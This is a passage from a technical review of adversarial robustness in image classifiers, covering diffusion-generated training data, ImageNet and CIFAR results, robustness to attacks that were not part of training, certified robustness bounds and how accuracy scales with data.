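| DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95 | 26.66 |
| EDM | ImageNet | 65.19 | 31.30 |

The EDM trained on TinyImageNet adds 1.8 points of robust accuracy, and replacing it with one trained on ImageNet adds another 7.9. About four fifths of the total gain therefore depends on photographs from outside TinyImageNet. Those photographs affect the classifier only through the generated images, which Wang and colleagues limited to the 200 TinyImageNet classes.

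The 7.9 points may overstate the value of the outside data. Wang and colleagues trained the TinyImageNet generator themselves but used a published ImageNet generator, so the two generators may differ in more than their training data. The ImageNet generator may also have been trained on some of TinyImageNet's test images.

The 1.8-point gain on TinyImageNet without outside data is small compared with the nine points from a million EDM images on CIFAR-10. A shortage of images per class can't fully explain the difference, because CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class and gained about seven points from a million EDM images. TinyImageNet's images have four times as many pixels and are harder to generate well, which may matter more.

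### What counts as outside data

Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 generators were trained only on each dataset's own training set, so those results use no outside data. The results in the table from ImageNet-trained generators do use outside data.

Outside data can also enter through the model that filters the images, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, or through the classifier's starting weights. For ImageNet, the starting weights are the most important route. Even choosing a generator by its FID uses a little outside information, because the Inception network used to compute the score was trained on ImageNet.

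None of this matters to someone who only wants a robust classifier and may use any data. For them, the missing comparison is with a network trained directly on the additional ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes. Without it, we can't tell whether passing those photographs through a generator works better than using them as they are.

### ImageNet

In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the recipe on ImageNet itself with two networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Both networks started from the published weights of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on other data. The attack budget was ε = 4/255, the standard ℓ∞ budget for this dataset. They generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion model that works on a compressed form of each picture. The table gives averages over three runs.

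| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.75 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67 | 54.88 | 50.75 |

On ImageNet, generated images added 4.9 points of ℓ∞ accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations between runs were at most 0.44 points. More generated images might help further, since this set was only about three times the size of the real training set. On CIFAR-10, adding four times as many generated images as real ones added 5.5 points, and a larger set added considerably more.

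The pretrained weights contributed more than the generated images. Huang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch, and it reached 48.06%, compared with 54.88% when training started from DINOv3. The from-scratch network seems to have used the generated images too. If so, it was 3.6 points less robust than the pretrained network trained without them. The from-scratch experiment varied only the alignment with diffusion features, so it doesn't measure how much generated images help an ImageNet classifier that has had no outside pretraining.

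The ImageNet runs took less compute than one might expect, because good starting weights allow a short run and the attack in training used three PGD steps instead of the usual ten. Each run took about 20 minutes per epoch for 100 epochs on four H100 GPUs, or roughly 130 GPU-hours, not counting image generation.

Rice and colleagues reached 37.3% on ImageNet in 2020, with the same budget but a weaker attack. The networks without generated images are more than twelve points above that, so most of the progress since then has come from better architectures, pretraining and training methods. Larger models also generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack in earlier work cited by *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, but Huang and colleagues tested only medium-sized ones.

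### Attacks that were not part of training

The last column of the ImageNet table shows accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, although all four networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 budget is 2.0 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker can change four of the 150,528 values across their entire range, or all of them by 1.3 steps out of 255. The ℓ∞ attacks in training could change every value by up to four steps.

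Generated images improved ConvNeXt-B's accuracy against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. ViT-B/16's accuracy rose against ℓ∞ attacks but fell from 53.26% to 50.75% against ℓ2 attacks. With three runs and a standard deviation of about one point, the drop is probably real. The generated images can't be the whole cause, because ConvNeXt-B improved when trained on the same ones. Aligning ViT-B/16 with the diffusion model's features raised its ℓ2 accuracy to 55.81%.

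On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues tested other groups' ℓ∞-trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 and ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, almost exactly the usual 128/255.

| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 70.25 |
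| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.00 |

ℓ2 accuracy generally rises along with ℓ∞ accuracy, but more slowly and not always. The WRN-70-16 is 3.4 points more robust than the best WRN-28-10 against ℓ∞ attacks and slightly less robust against ℓ2 attacks. The IKL loss had a similar effect on the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, raising ℓ∞ accuracy slightly and lowering ℓ2 accuracy by 0.64 points. Researchers tune these methods on the ℓ∞ benchmark, so some of the later gains may be specific to it.

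Training against the attack used in testing still improves robustness more than adding millions of generated images. A WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks on real images alone reached 74.50% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks in 2020, higher than any network in the table. With 50 million generated images and ℓ2 attacks in training, the same architecture reached 84.86%, about 15 points above its ℓ∞-trained counterpart. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't treat the ℓ∞ figure as a general measure of robustness.

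Common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, are even less like the attacks used in training, and the evidence on them is indirect. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on corrupted images, artistic renditions, pictures partly covered by geometric masks and other visible changes. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4 points. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these two effects overlap. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data.

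Those results concern existing models and mostly real images, so they don't show what generated images do in adversarial training. The study also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on masked images. The network's robustness carried over to masks of other shapes but not other colours. This fits the ℓ2 results, since robustness to one kind of change carried over only to fairly similar ones.

### Proven guarantees

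AutoAttack can show only that particular attacks fail. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. As Brau and colleagues explain, the cheapest proofs use the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. Let $F_j(x)$ be the score of class $j$, and let $y$ be the class with the highest score. Then no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

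$$C(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. A perturbation of length $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$, which can narrow the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. With $L=1$ and top scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the guaranteed distance is 0.21, or 54/255. The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers usually keep each layer's constant at or below 1.

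Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which $C(x)$ is at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound. The usual ℓ2 budget for certified networks is 36/255, just over a quarter of the usual budget for adversarial training.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added Wang and colleagues' EDM images to the training data for four kinds of certified network. They kept the share of real data at 0.3 and tried 1, 5 and 10 million generated images. The table gives certified accuracy without generated images and with the best of the three sets, after the same number of epochs.

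| Network | Budget | CIFAR-10, without (%) | CIFAR-10, with (%) | CIFAR-100, without (%) | CIFAR-100, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 9.36 | 10.47 |
| SortNet, with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72 | 41.32 | – | – |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50 | 41.78 | 9.20 | 17.28 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39 | 69.05 | 32.92 | 36.56 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.12 | 36.41 | 38.90 |

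Every network improved with generated images, usually by between one and five points. The largest gain, 8.1 points for SortNet on CIFAR-100, probably overstates the benefit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting, helps SortNet when it has only real images. Altstidl and colleagues removed it for the CIFAR-100 test, which may have lowered the score of the network trained without generated images. On CIFAR-10, where results are available with and without dropout, SortNet gained 5.3 points without dropout, but only about two points over the best version trained on real images.

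Dropout also illustrates their main finding, that overfitting predicts the gain. Removing it increased the difference between SortNet's training and test accuracy on clean images from 4.2 to 12.9 points, and the best gain from generated images rose from 1.6 to 4.3 points after 3,000 epochs. Altstidl and colleagues found the same relationship in all four kinds of network, although the gain at a given level of overfitting differed between them.

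Unlike adversarial training, certified training hardly suffers from robust overfitting. Certified accuracy at the last epoch was always within half a point of the best epoch's. Generated images still helped, so they must do more than prevent a late decline. Using more than a million images made little difference, but training longer consistently helped, much as in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

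Networks with proven guarantees are still much less accurate than adversarially trained ones. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best SortNet had 41.78% certified and 54.75% clean accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network of the same year had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% on clean images. Altstidl and colleagues left out ImageNet because deterministic certified accuracy there was barely better than guessing.

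### How certified accuracy grows with data

The 8.9-point gain that Hu and colleagues reported for their certified network on CIFAR-10 is larger than any in the table. Real images would probably have helped more. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained certified networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with the same total computation for each. Doubling the number of real images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. At that rate, about 120,000 extra real images would have produced the same gain as the million generated ones. This estimate is rough because the networks differed and the rate must slow as accuracy approaches 100%.

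Accuracy that rises by a fixed amount with each doubling is growing with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Prach and Lampert suggest a simple reason. Suppose that the prediction for a test image depends only on a few of the most similar training images. The $n$th training image then has a chance of roughly $1/n$ of being among them. Adding these chances up gives

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\approx\ln n,$$

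so each doubling brings about the same number of useful images.

Certified accuracy kept rising with more generated images, up to a million, but the gains eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size. Prach and Lampert suspect this is partly because generated images are of lower quality.

They also tested whether certified networks lack the capacity to be robust, which is how Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of easy generated images. After 3,000 epochs without augmentation, the tested networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly but still did badly on test images. For a training set of this size, the main shortage therefore seems to be of data. A network trained on a shorter schedule with the usual augmentation may still lack capacity, so both explanations could hold.

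Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which no generator can make up for a shortage of training samples. For $n=50{,}000$ samples, each point has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but unknown rule assigns a label to each of their roughly 4 million combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. A classifier that uses this sign is always right when there is no attack, but an attacker can set the number to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to predict the label from the first 22 coordinates, and the samples give the labels for only about 1% of the combinations. Averaged over all possible rules, any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%. This includes methods that train a generator first, because a generator trained on the same samples can't supply the missing labels.

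CIFAR-10 partly resembles the constructed problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly from what remained. A robust network can't rely on such faint signals, because an attacker can erase them. But CIFAR-10 can't be as extreme as the constructed problem, because generated images help on CIFAR-10 and would not help at all on the constructed problem.

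### Copies, inherited errors and uneven gains

A generator can pass on its own faults, including copies of its training images. In DeepMind's nearest-neighbour test, DDPM images were about equally likely to have their closest match among the training images and the test images, which suggested no copying. But when the researchers measured similarity with a different network, VGG, the closest match was a training image for 31.2% of the DDPM images and a test image for 26.4%. With 10,000 images, that difference is too large to be chance, so the DDPM may copy slightly. The generated images still covered 44.1% of the training images and 43.8% of the test images, which suggests that any copying is limited.

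A near copy of a training photograph does little harm when it shows a frog or a truck, but publishing a generated set of medical images or faces could expose a picture that was meant to stay private. We can't estimate how likely that is from the CIFAR-10 measurements, because copying depends on the generator and the dataset.

Errors can also pass from the generator to the classifier. If the generator rarely produces a certain kind of cat, or renders it badly, the generated images do little to help the robust classifier recognize it, and wrong pseudo-labels or a confidence filter can make this worse. All the accuracies above are averages over classes, so they would hide such a problem. Reporting robust accuracy for each class, with and without generated images, would reveal differences between classes, but not between kinds of cat.

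### Beyond image classification

All the experiments above test image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues list other tasks and kinds of data as future work. Brau and colleagues note that small perturbations also fool systems that process sound, detect anomalies or locate objects in pictures, so these systems need defenses too.

The method requires a good generator, an accurate labeller and a perturbation budget that leaves the correct label unchanged. Sound seems the easiest next step, because an attacker can change a recording by small amounts, as with the colour values in an image. Object detection would need a labeller that draws boxes as well as naming classes. Text is harder, because replacing even one word can change a sentence's meaning, and no simple numerical limit separates harmless changes from important ones.
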